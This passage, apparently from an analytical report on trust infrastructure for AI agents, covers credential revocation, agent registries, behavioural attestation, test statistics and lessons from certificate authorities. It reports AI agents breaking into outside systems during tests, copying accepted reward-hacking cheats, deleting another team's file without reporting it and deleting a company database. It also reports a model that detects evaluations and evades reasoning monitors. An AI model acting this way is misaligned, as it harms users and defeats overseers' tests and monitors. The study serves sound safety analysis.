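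Revocation speed was irrelevant here too, for the opposite reason. Anthropic controlled the model and could stop the test as soon as it discovered the problem. If an agent acted at a steady rate for 72 days before anyone noticed, cutting the time a revocation takes to spread from 24 hours to five minutes would reduce exposure by 1.4%. The nine days between discovery and notification fall outside the formula because the test had already stopped, but the police could have acted on a false tip during that time if the site hadn't filtered it out.

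The tip did little damage. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that all the cases it had identified there had "minimal real-world impact". It still turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Anthropic has had even longer delays in finding incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth, from January, because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found that case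 in August, while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious. Anthropic had complete records of its own models' actions and still needed several months to find one break-in. A company that deals with somebody else's agent sees only the messages that agent sends it.

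No customer was waiting for a result in these tests. A supplier that checks its bank account every evening would probably notice missing payments within a day or two. Leaked data could go unnoticed for much longer, because the owner still has the original.

### The case for credentials that expire quickly

Short-lived credentials don't provide revocation in under a second, but they are still useful, mainly because they need little cooperation from the relying party. A payment agent that checks for revocation has to fetch a revocation list, and many programs proceed without it if the fetch fails. Enforcing an expiry date takes only a roughly accurate clock, so an attacker who blocks access to the list can use a revoked credential only until it expires.

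They also limit the damage from thefts that nobody discovers. If a thief copies a credential and its key but can't obtain renewals, the copy stops working when the credential expires. This protection doesn't depend on detection, so the earlier calculation understates it. The protection is lost if the thief can also use the account that requests renewals.

Short-lived credentials make agents more dependent on the issuer. The ANS draft sets a target of 99.9% uptime for a registration authority, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. Courtney and colleagues point out that agents already registered can keep dealing with one another during an outage, because their certificates remain valid. But if credentials lasted only five minutes, a one-hour outage at a service that met the same target would stop every agent that relied on it within five minutes. The same outage would not interrupt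 agents whose credentials lasted a week and were renewed a few days early.

An operator could reasonably use both kinds. The invoicing agent's identity might last days or weeks, while its permission to move money might last minutes. If the permission service failed, the agent could still answer questions and receive orders, but payments would wait, which is often right when nobody can confirm they are allowed.

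### Shutting down the wrong agent

A system that can stop dishonest agents within seconds can also stop honest ones that fast. Raskar and colleagues want "kill-switch policies" enforced in the index or its registries. Whoever controlled such a switch could halt a company's trade with all its customers at once. On the web, when a site's certificate is revoked by mistake, many visitors can often still reach the site for a while because their software doesn't check for revocation. A faster system would remove this accidental protection.

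Mistakes would be common if machines alone decided when to revoke an agent's credentials. Suppose monitors check a million agents every day, ten of which are faulty, and wrongly flag one honest agent in a thousand. Even if they catch all ten faulty agents, they also flag about 1,000 honest ones. If every flag led automatically to revocation, about 99% of the agents shut down each day would have done nothing wrong.

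To guard against this, the ANS draft lets a monitor report a problem but not revoke anything. Before the registration authority acts, it must have reports with evidence from more than one monitor and must then repeat the check itself. Even then, it first only hides the agent from indexes, a step called suppression that it can reverse, whereas a revocation is permanent.

Waiting for more than one report adds delay. If two monitors each notice a changed record at a random moment within 24 hours, the earlier report arrives after eight hours on average and the later one after 16. The extra eight hours seem acceptable in exchange for protection against a single faulty or malicious monitor. The protection is weaker if both monitors use the same software or data, because they may then make the same mistake.

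Suppression is a mild measure partly because it does little. It hides the invoicing agent from customers who are looking for a supplier, but existing customers' payment agents can keep paying it if they already have its address. Those existing customers have the most to lose in the $50,000 case. They would be safer if their payment agents also held payments to suppressed agents, but a mistaken suppression would then do more damage.

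Revoking an agent could do damage well beyond the agent itself. If 1,000 suppliers rent invoicing agents from one software company, and those agents all depend on the company's currency-conversion agent, revoking the currency-conversion agent stops all 1,000 suppliers from sending foreign invoices. A sudden stop can also leave work half done, for example when a trader has shipped an order that the payment agent hasn't yet paid for.

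This makes false accusations attractive to a competitor or a blackmailer. Someone who steals the operator's signing key can simply request revocation, because the draft uses that key to authenticate such requests. Short-lived credentials create another risk, because an issuer can shut an agent down by not renewing them. A refused renewal may look like a technical fault, whereas a revocation under ANS leaves a log entry that the operator can show to a court.

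A fair hearing takes time, as the two months for a domain-name dispute suggest, but an agent that is taking money can't be left running until the hearing ends. Banks deal with a similar problem by freezing an account before investigating. For agents, an automatic hold could last an hour, a longer hold could require a person's approval, and a permanent ban could require a hearing. Neither ANS nor NANDA has yet set out a procedure for disputes. Courtney and colleagues leave arbitration to a future paper on governance, and Raskar and colleagues also list it as future work.

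Permanent revocation under ANS ends only one registration, and the operator can apply for another under a new version number. The draft's target for processing a typical activation is under two minutes, and its listed checks don't cover whether the operator has had an agent revoked before. A fraudster who still controlled the domain could therefore return as quickly as an honest supplier recovering from a mistake.

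## What it would take to attest behaviour

The ANS registration authority leaves it to others to vouch for an agent's conduct. A customer that wants to know how the supplier's invoicing agent will act therefore needs a behavioural attestation, a signed statement about what an agent does or will do. Four kinds of evidence could support such a statement, and designers of agent indexes often fail to distinguish them.

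| Evidence | Who produces it | What it establishes | What can change while it stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of running code | A processor in the operator's server | That machine loaded a particular program | The agent's memory, its incoming messages, outside tools, and any model it reaches through an API |
| Test results | An outside tester or the operator | How the agent did on certain tasks on a certain date | The code, model and instructions, unless the result names a version that customers can check |
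| Records of past actions | The operator, its customers or a payment company | Somebody recorded these actions | The code, the model, the instructions and the owner |
| Reputation scores | A scoring service | What the service's formula gives for the data it holds | All of these, and the formula |

### Proof of which program is running

An operator can publish a hash of its agent's code, but a customer can't see whether the operator's server runs that code. Hardware attestation addresses this. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't easily read or alter it. If the supplier ran its invoicing agent in a TEE, a check would go roughly as follows:

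1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads.
2. The payment agent sends a random value, so that the supplier can't replay an old answer.
3. The processor signs the hash, the random value and the program's connection key. The chip's maker has certified the signing key.
4. The payment agent verifies the signature and looks for the hash on a list of versions that a trusted reviewer has examined.
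5. The payment agent connects using the connection key, so its messages reach the program that the processor measured.

Like a CA's domain check, this gives a yes or a no and takes moments. It would also let customers check an ANS version number, which is currently only a declaration. If the supplier had built postmark-mcp into its program, the malicious update would have changed the hash. Payment agents could then have held the supplier's invoices until someone reviewed the new version. Courtney and colleagues expect TEEs and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to "close the application integrity gap".

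That gap is smaller than the gap in knowledge about behaviour. The hash covers what the processor loaded, but not the agent's memory or its customers' messages, which arrive later. If the operator rents its model through an API, the trusted execution environment (TEE) contains only the instructions and connecting code. The model that writes the invoices runs on another company's machines, so that company would have to attest its model too.

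A reviewer who knows exactly which program is running can read its code, as Koi did with postmark-mcp. But a language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them whether the agent will one day change an account number. The reviewer has to run the model and watch what it does.

Hardware attestation is also weaker against the operator than against an outside intruder. Researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted signing keys from processors of this kind, and the supplier or its cloud company always has that access.

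Existing directories prove less than a TEE would. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five of them. The AGNTCY directory names each record by its hash and signs it to show where it came from, so a client can reject an altered record. The registry for MCP servers stores only descriptions and relies on package registries such as npm, where postmark-mcp appeared, to keep the code safe. In Google's A2A protocol, each operator writes its own agent's description. None of these three systems shows a customer what a remote server is running.

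### Logs and scores

In *Upgrade or Switch*, Raskar and colleagues list "cryptographic proof of behaviour" among the things agents will need. Under that heading they ask for code-integrity attestations and tamper-evident execution logs. The attestations identify a program and the logs preserve its history, but neither amounts to proof of behaviour.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry typically includes a hash of the one before, so anyone who later edits an entry breaks the chain. But the operator's software writes the entries. If an invoicing agent sends a false invoice and never logs it, the chain remains intact. Customers' records would expose the omission if somebody compared them with the log.

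Logs can also be incomplete for ordinary reasons. The sample AgentFacts document in *Beyond DNS*, by Raskar and colleagues, has monitoring settings that appear to record a tenth of requests and keep the records for seven days. With those settings, a single false invoice would have a 90% chance of not being recorded. Even if it were recorded, a customer who noticed it after two weeks would find that the record had been deleted.

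A reputation score condenses such records into a number that depends heavily on the formula. Suppose a fraudster's agent sends 1,000 honest invoices for $20 each and then a false one for $50,000. Its business was 99.9% honest by number of invoices but 71% fraudulent by value. Before the last invoice, both formulas would have given it a perfect score.

### Where the ANS layers and AgentFacts fit

Courtney and colleagues divide trust data into three layers, with different suppliers and different rates of change.

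- Foundational identity comes from ANS itself. It covers control of the domain, the certificates and a hash of the agent's description, if the operator submits one. It contains none of the four kinds of evidence about behaviour.
- Operational maturity comes from outside attestors, and updates yearly for an audit or quarterly for a compliance scan. Examples are SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess a company's security controls, certificates of compliance with American health-privacy law, and lists of software components.
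- Behavioural reputation consists of transaction records, settlement rates and dispute flags. It can update in seconds, though the records may go back months.

The middle layer mixes evidence about a company with evidence about code. A SOC 2 report might establish that the supplier controls who can edit its agent's instructions, but the accountants don't test whether the agent writes correct invoices. The draft gives no example of a test of the agent's behaviour. An operator could add one to the claims in its Trust Card, but Courtney and colleagues have not yet defined standard types of claim or a way to accredit their issuers.

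A scoring service, which the draft calls a Trust Index, would combine all three layers. Paperwork can raise an agent's scores. Hosting a Trust Card raises its integrity score, and a Legal Entity Identifier raises its identity score. If a payment agent adds these to the conduct score and looks only at the total, a dishonest operator can offset a poor conduct score by filling in optional fields.

AgentFacts puts similar material into one signed document. The sample describes a translation agent with a performance score of 4.8 on an unstated scale, an error rate of 0.3% and a last audit on 1 April 2025 by "Capabilities Auditor v2.1". Salesforce provides the agent and also issued its certification, which has the level "verified". The certification is dated 15 March, so it can't be based on that audit. The values are illustrative, but a program that checked only the signature and the expiry date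 would accept all of them.

*Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025) adds fields for third-party certifications, reputation scores and content flags, which an operator may declare for itself. It describes a filter that would use these fields to exclude unsuitable agents, much as a search engine's safe mode hides explicit pages. A school could, for example, admit only agents certified by a family-safety organisation, but the filter's reliability would depend on how well that organisation tested them.

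In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar and colleagues write that signed claims ensure agents "cannot spoof skills". A signature prevents an agent from forging an auditor's statement, but it doesn't make the statement true. The paper's more useful safeguard is that a customer can require two independent audits.

### Why there is no random value for honesty

An applicant can demonstrate control of a domain by publishing a CA's random value, but no comparable task demonstrates that an agent is honest. A tester can send the invoicing agent an order and check the invoice, but a dishonest agent can pass by billing correctly that time. One observation can also establish that an applicant controls a domain now, but a test on one order can't establish that an agent will bill correctly on every order it ever receives.

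Testers can also disagree about the result. Two testers may differ over whether an agent that rounded up a delivery charge made an error, followed an unclear contract or cheated.

Testers can estimate how often an agent fails, as engineers do for brakes and light bulbs. The estimate is useful, but it takes many more trials than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each trial with the same probability *p*, whatever happened in the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is

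(1 − p)ⁿ

After *n* clean trials, a tester can reject any value of *p* that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The boundary is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The table applies this rule to an agent that makes 10,000 payments a day.

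| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

For an agent that makes 10,000 payments a day, a test of 1,000 payments without an error is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with 30 wrong payments a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000, or one wrong payment every ten days, takes 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the same bound takes about 474,000.

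The figure of 30 errors is an upper bound, not an estimate. The agent may never fail, and a tester with other reasons to think it won't can reasonably expect fewer than 30, but a customer that has only the test result can't exclude 30.

Running 300,000 trials is feasible for software. At ten cents each, they would cost $30,000, which a bank could easily afford but a bakery couldn't. The harder problem is that the formula holds only if the trials resemble the agent's later work, nobody is choosing inputs to make the agent fail, and the agent stays the same.

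### When the inputs change

An agent's failure rate can rise from near zero to near 100% because of what other agents show it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. The only way to pass was to write code that exploited the fault, which the instructions forbade. Passing a check by such a shortcut instead of doing the job is called reward hacking.

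Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. The cheating rate for OpenAI's older gpt-4.1 rose from 9% to 86% after one accepted cheat.

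In another of the 17 experiments, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated while the record was empty. An assessor who saw only that result would put the cheating rate below about 2%, using the rule of three. That estimate would be correct for agents with an empty record, but it wouldn't help predict what they did after seeing an accepted cheat.

Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record copied it, even though nearly all of those cheats were labelled "rejected". A warning from an honest agent helped more than the label, particularly when the record contained no accepted cheat.

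Memory also affected how often agents cheated. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, even with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. An operator that starts each customer's job with a clean memory may therefore get conduct closer to what a tester measured.

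All these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The figures don't measure how often an invoicing agent would copy another agent's fraud. But an agent index exists so that agents can deal with one another, and testing one agent by itself doesn't show how it behaves with others.

### Hostile counterparties

An attacker doesn't send typical messages. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 contest in which people tried to make AI models break their rules. The share of attempts that worked ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

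A rate of 0.3% per attempt looks reassuring, but an attacker can try again. With 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The rule of three also applies to attackers, though real attackers should need fewer attempts than it implies because they learn from their failures and from one another. A payment agent that accepts messages from anyone could receive 1,000 attempts in an afternoon, and one success may be enough to redirect a large payment.

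Gray Swan (2025) reported that attacks of this kind succeeded 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in a contest held the year before. According to The Decoder, no model fully followed its own security rules, and the successful attacks included access to private data and illegal financial transactions.

### Updates

Strictly speaking, each change to the code, model or instructions restarts the count. An agent that makes 10,000 payments a day needs 30 days without a failure to accumulate 300,000 trials from real business. If its operator changes it every week, no version accumulates more than 70,000 trials, which supports a bound on the failure rate of about 4 in 100,000.

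The operator could carry over trials from the previous version by assuming that the change made no difference. That assumption is often correct, but OpenAI made a similar one about an update to GPT-4o that turned out to make the model flatter users. A sensible compromise would be to repeat a fixed set of tests after each change and discard the old record if the results changed. This would catch large changes in common situations but could easily miss a rise from 1 failure in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000.

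### How often current models cheat

Published tests already show very large differences between models. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios and 20 models. The scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant ran five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, a user asked an agent to free space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

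| Model | Runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

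A customer would want to know which of these models the invoicing agent uses. The developer's name isn't enough, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A model's test result helps the customer only if there is separate evidence that the agent uses that model.

The percentages are much less useful as predictions. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent making 10,000 payments a day would cheat 80 times a day, but that rate may not apply to the supplier's agent, because Gray Swan did not test it with the supplier's instructions. Repeating a scenario also adds less information than testing a new one. Suppose a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, and they were a random sample of the situations it might meet. By the rule of three, it could still cheat in up to about 12% of situations, however many times each scenario ran.

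Results depend heavily on the evaluation. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but never in Vaid's experiments, where it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

An agent's instructions also affect its behaviour. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Stricter instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the system running the test. An operator can therefore raise or lower its agent's rate of cheating by editing the system prompt.

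### Failures that testers miss

The rule of three assumes that no trial failed, but a tester can know only that they *detected* no failure. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under the basic instructions, while an earlier study of the same benchmark found it in 3.4%. The models and methods differed, so the gap isn't purely due to error by the earlier auditors.

Institutes that do such audits acknowledge the limits of their measurements. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, the British government's AI Security Institute describes using a language model to search records of other models' reasoning and actions for cheating. Because this monitor may miss some cases, the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise presents its figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model.

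If a monitor catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. After a thousand trials with no detected failures, the bound would then be 60 wrong payments a day instead of 30.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts an agent's later behaviour only if the agent would act the same way when not being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports increased signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

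GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. It may be the most honest model listed, or it may behave better when it recognises a test, and an assessor can't tell which from the score alone. The system card's finding means that an assessor can't treat a clean run as a random sample of the model's ordinary conduct, though it is not evidence that the model cheats more in real work.

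Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise the answers from training data. A model could still recognise an unfamiliar test from its artificial details, such as a company with no history or a file that is suspiciously easy to find. Tests that use real orders are harder to recognise. A customer could place a small genuine order and check the invoice, and the invoicing agent would have little to distinguish that order from other business.

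### Tests that customers can verify

Even if a test is good, the tester may not have run it as described, or on the model that customers now use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using trusted execution environments (TEEs) to address this. The auditor's code and questions go into the TEE with the provider's model. The benchmark runs there, and the hardware signs a statement of what ran and the result. A public registry publishes the statement so that users can verify that they are dealing with a model that passed.

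A provider doesn't want to hand its model to an auditor, and an auditor doesn't want to hand over questions that the provider could use for training. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), neither has to reveal its material to the other.

The researchers built a prototype and ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama-3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. This shows the method is feasible for one model answering a fixed set of questions. An agent is harder to audit this way because it uses outside tools, whose outputs the TEE doesn't control, and accumulates memory after the audit.

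The proposal is useful to an agent index mainly because it ties a test result to an exact model. In the $50,000 case, the payment agent could have detected the unannounced change of model if the supplier's security audit had named the model's hash and the supplier had served the model from a TEE. But the signature covers only how the test ran. The hardware would still sign a misleading result if the auditor asked easy questions or the model recognised the benchmark.

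### Does an index have to attest behaviour?

The argument that an index should attest behaviour rests on four premises: customers lose money because of what genuine agents do, not only because of impostors; they can't judge an unfamiliar agent before dealing with it; someone else can judge it well enough to be relied on; and nothing cheaper would protect them equally well.

A genuine agent can still cause harm. Nobody impersonated the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, so a perfect identity check would not have prevented the deletion.

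Customers can judge for themselves to some extent by starting with small orders, but they learn slowly. After twenty clean orders, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. If 1,000 customers pool the results of 20 clean orders each, that upper limit falls to 0.015%, as long as the orders are independent and the customers report honestly. This is the best reason to share records of past actions, and sharing them doesn't require a laboratory test or special hardware.

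Whether somebody else can judge an agent's behaviour well enough depends on the purpose. Current tests can distinguish a model that cheats in 1% of runs from one that cheats in 60%, which is enough to rule out some models for unsupervised payments. They can't show that an agent will make fewer than one wrong payment in 100,000 when it faces new situations, hostile messages and later updates. A signed pass that didn't state these limits could do harm if it led customers to relax their own checks.

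The weakest premise is that nothing cheaper would work. A customer can limit what an agent is able to do, whatever its record.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Suppose the payment agent's company sends every payment through a small, fixed program that the agent can't change. The program pays only the bank account in the supplier's contract, only up to the amount of the purchase order, and only after the warehouse has confirmed delivery. An invoicing agent with a very bad record could then send false account numbers repeatedly, and the program would never pay money into those accounts.

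Payment limits and tests can be compared by how much they reduce possible losses. After 1,000 clean trials, the agent that makes 10,000 payments a day might still make 30 wrong ones. If each payment is at most $100, the loss could be up to $3,000 a day. Raising the number of clean trials to 10,000 cuts this to $300, and so does lowering the maximum payment to $10. The lower maximum needs no extra trials, but it doesn't work for a company with larger bills.

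A limit on total payments still holds when the assumptions behind the tests fail. If a change in inputs raised the failure rate from 0.3% to 94%, as an accepted cheat can do to a coding agent, $10 payments would put up to $94,000 a day at risk. A daily limit of $1,000 on all payments would cap the company's loss at that amount.

Some experimental evidence supports placing limits outside the model. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang told five leading models to cheat and applied one fixed policy to their tool calls. The policy cut successful cheats by roughly 79%. Dang works for Cogent, the security company that published the result. Because the policy worked on models that had been told to cheat, its effect doesn't depend on their honesty or on whether they recognise a test.

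Alongside certifications and scores, Wang and colleagues propose that companies restrict which outside agents their own agents may contact and what data they exchange. A company can apply such restrictions to an agent that no index lists.

Strict limits make agents less useful. A payment agent that pays only known accounts can't buy from a new trader, which is the case an agent index is supposed to serve. Spending limits also don't protect a confidential price list that the agent has already sent, and a company can't use them to judge whether another agent's tax advice is sound. In such cases, evidence about past conduct and test results is worth obtaining, even with wide margins of error.

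A supplier could protect confidential data by running its agent behind a short filter program that blocks mail to any address not listed in the order. Hardware attestation from a TEE could prove to customers that the filter was running. Reviewers can read the whole filter, which they can't do with a model. A filter that inspected every outgoing message would have stopped the blind copies that postmark-mcp added, whichever model wrote the invoices. It wouldn't stop the agent from sending the price list to someone who was allowed to receive mail but not to see the prices.

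## Who would vouch for agents, and who would check them

Payment limits and filters don't cover every case, so some customers will have to rely on an attestor, an outside tester or auditor who signs a statement about an agent. A supplier would probably pay the attestor to examine its invoicing agent, because a good report brings in business. The supplier's customers would lose money if the report were wrong, but they have no contract with the attestor and may never have heard of it.

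This arrangement favours lax attestors. Edelman (2006) made this point about website seals in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. The certifier earns a fee for each seal it issues and nothing for rejecting an applicant. A strict certifier also loses applicants to its rivals.

CAs sell to websites on similar terms, and a website has even less reason to pay for a careful one. In 2011 browsers accepted certificates from about 600 CAs, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Any of them could issue a certificate for any site, so a website that bought from the most careful CA was just as exposed to a forger who broke into the least careful one.

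Browser makers limited the problem because a CA can't choose which browser its customers' visitors use, so it can't escape a strict root programme by moving to a laxer one, the way an applicant can switch to a laxer certifier. Browser makers aren't fully separate from the CAs they check, since Google runs both a root programme and a CA.

### DigiNotar: seven weeks of false certificates

In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the DigiNotar break-in for the Dutch government. The intruder entered the company's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and made the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and hired a security firm. By the end of July it believed it had contained the intrusion.

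On 28 August somebody publicly posted a certificate for Google's subdomains that DigiNotar had signed and not revoked. For weeks an attacker had been using it to intercept traffic to Google, almost all of it from Iran. Browsers at 298,140 internet addresses had checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still valid, which gives a rough idea of the number of victims.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out more. The intruder had taken over all eight servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on those same servers, and the investigators found evidence of tampering.

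Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing the company completely. DigiNotar had known about some of the false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, although some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Nobody could establish how many existed, and attackers were already using them.

Another CA, Comodo, had issued false certificates earlier that year and stayed on Mozilla's list. Mozilla said this was because Comodo had reported and contained the problem immediately. But Comodo also had about a quarter of the world market, and ENISA suggested that CAs of that size might be too large to fail. Two cases aren't enough to tell whether candour or size kept Comodo on the list.

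An independent auditor examined DigiNotar every year against a European standard for CAs, but the audits did not expose the weak administrator passwords and lack of antivirus protection that investigators later found. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar because of a certificate that anyone could inspect.

### Entrust: a cut-off date instead of a removal

Removing a CA outright also punishes its customers, whose sites suddenly stop working in browsers. Browser makers have since found a milder penalty, which they used against Entrust, one of the oldest CAs.

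On 27 June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates by default. Google based the decision on six years of public incident reports, in which it saw repeated rule violations, broken promises to improve and no measurable progress. It cited no break-in. A few hours earlier, Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) had described persistent problems going back to 2020.

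Chrome set a cut-off of 11 November 2024 and kept accepting certificates issued by that date until they expired, so Entrust's customers had over four months to find another CA, and longer if they renewed just before the deadline. Apple and Mozilla set cut-offs later the same month, according to *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates*, a page by Entrust's competitor DigiCert. Writing for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) said the company was disappointed but added, "We understand what led us here."

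A cut-off date makes it easier to punish a large CA, but it works only if the CA can't backdate certificates. When readers asked about backdating in 2011, a Mozilla engineer conceded that an intruder with the right kind of signing certificate could forge the dates. Chrome avoids the problem by relying on a timestamp from an independent log instead of the date the CA writes.

Google has used its power several times since. In May 2025 it announced that Chrome would stop trusting Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock by default. Firmaprofesional (2026), another CA, reported that Google had contacted it on 10 July 2026 about certificates that broke the rule limiting a root to websites. Google set a cut-off of 30 September, and Firmaprofesional decided to ask browser makers to remove the root instead of seeking an exemption.

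### How Certificate Transparency exposes a false certificate

The independent logs belong to a system called Certificate Transparency, which began in 2013 after DigiNotar and other CA failures, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*. The project's own site, Certificate Transparency, describes the process in roughly these steps:

1. Once the supplier has shown that it controls the domain, the CA prepares a precertificate. This has the same contents as the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA needs this version because the final certificate has to include receipts from the logs, and a log gives a receipt only for something it has received.
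2. The CA submits the precertificate to several logs. Each immediately returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the entry within a set period, usually 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the supplier. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
4. Each log adds the entry to its tree of hashes, and its operator signs the new top hash.
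5. When somebody visits the supplier's site, the browser checks the timestamps along with the certificate.
6. Monitors, which anyone can run, read the new entries and check that the log has only grown. They alert domain owners who have subscribed.

A monitor can check that an entry is present without downloading the whole log. Suppose a log holds eight certificates and the monitor is checking for the third. It needs three hashes from the log: the hash of the fourth certificate, the hash covering the first and second, and the hash covering the fifth to eighth. The monitor hashes the third certificate and combines the result with the fourth's hash, then with the hash for the first pair, and finally with the hash for the last four. If the result equals the signed top hash, the third certificate is in the log.

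If browsers had required timestamps from public logs in 2011, they would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's Google certificate unless it had been submitted to a log. The certificate would then have appeared there within about a day, and Google could have found it seven weeks sooner. An attacker can still do a lot of harm in a day, and a domain owner who never looks at the logs gets no warning.

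Agents get less protection from these logs than people with browsers do. Ristić warns that certificates for other uses, such as APIs, may go unlogged because logging is a browser requirement, and that criminals will seek out unlogged certificates. Google has since narrowed the gap by requiring CAs on Chrome's list to log every website certificate before issuing it, starting 15 June 2026. But an intruder who controls a CA won't obey that rule, and a payment agent that connects through an ordinary software library usually won't detect that the log timestamps are missing.

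### Why the discipline worked

A false certificate carries the CA's own signature. Google could check the certificate DigiNotar had signed, confirm that Google had never requested it, and show it to anyone who doubted that it had been issued. Nobody had to trust DigiNotar's account or prove what its staff intended.

Browser makers have extended this openness to smaller faults. Google's policy requires CAs to report every incident publicly, however slight its effect seems. Let's Encrypt's *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026) is a typical report, filed because the CA had missed a deadline for adding a statement to its policy document. A long series of such reports can lead browser makers to stop trusting a CA, as happened to Entrust.

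CAs must still be audited at least once a year, but Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) notes that the usual audit reports show little of the controls and testing behind their conclusions. For audit periods starting from July 2027, Mozilla will require CAs to obtain a second report that describes what the auditor tested and any faults found.

A handful of browser makers could act on the evidence for nearly everyone with a software update. The evidence would have achieved little if every website or visitor had to act on it separately. One reader of Mozilla's DigiNotar post complained that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

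### A false statement about conduct leaves less evidence

A log can expose false statements about an agent's identity in much the same way. If the supplier never requested a registration that appears in the log under its domain, the entry is evidence against whoever approved it.

Statements about conduct are much harder to disprove. Suppose an attestor certifies that the invoicing agent gets at most one invoice in 1,000 wrong, and the true rate is three in 1,000. A customer that receives 1,000 invoices will typically find three errors. But at the certified rate, three or more errors would still turn up about 8% of the time, so the attestor could reasonably blame bad luck. Six or more errors in 2,000 invoices would turn up less than 2% of the time, but a customer that gets 20 invoices a month would need more than eight years to receive 2,000.

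Even then, the attestor could also argue that its tests were sound and that the agent had changed afterwards, and it would often be right. A CA has no such defence when it issues a certificate that the domain's owner never requested.

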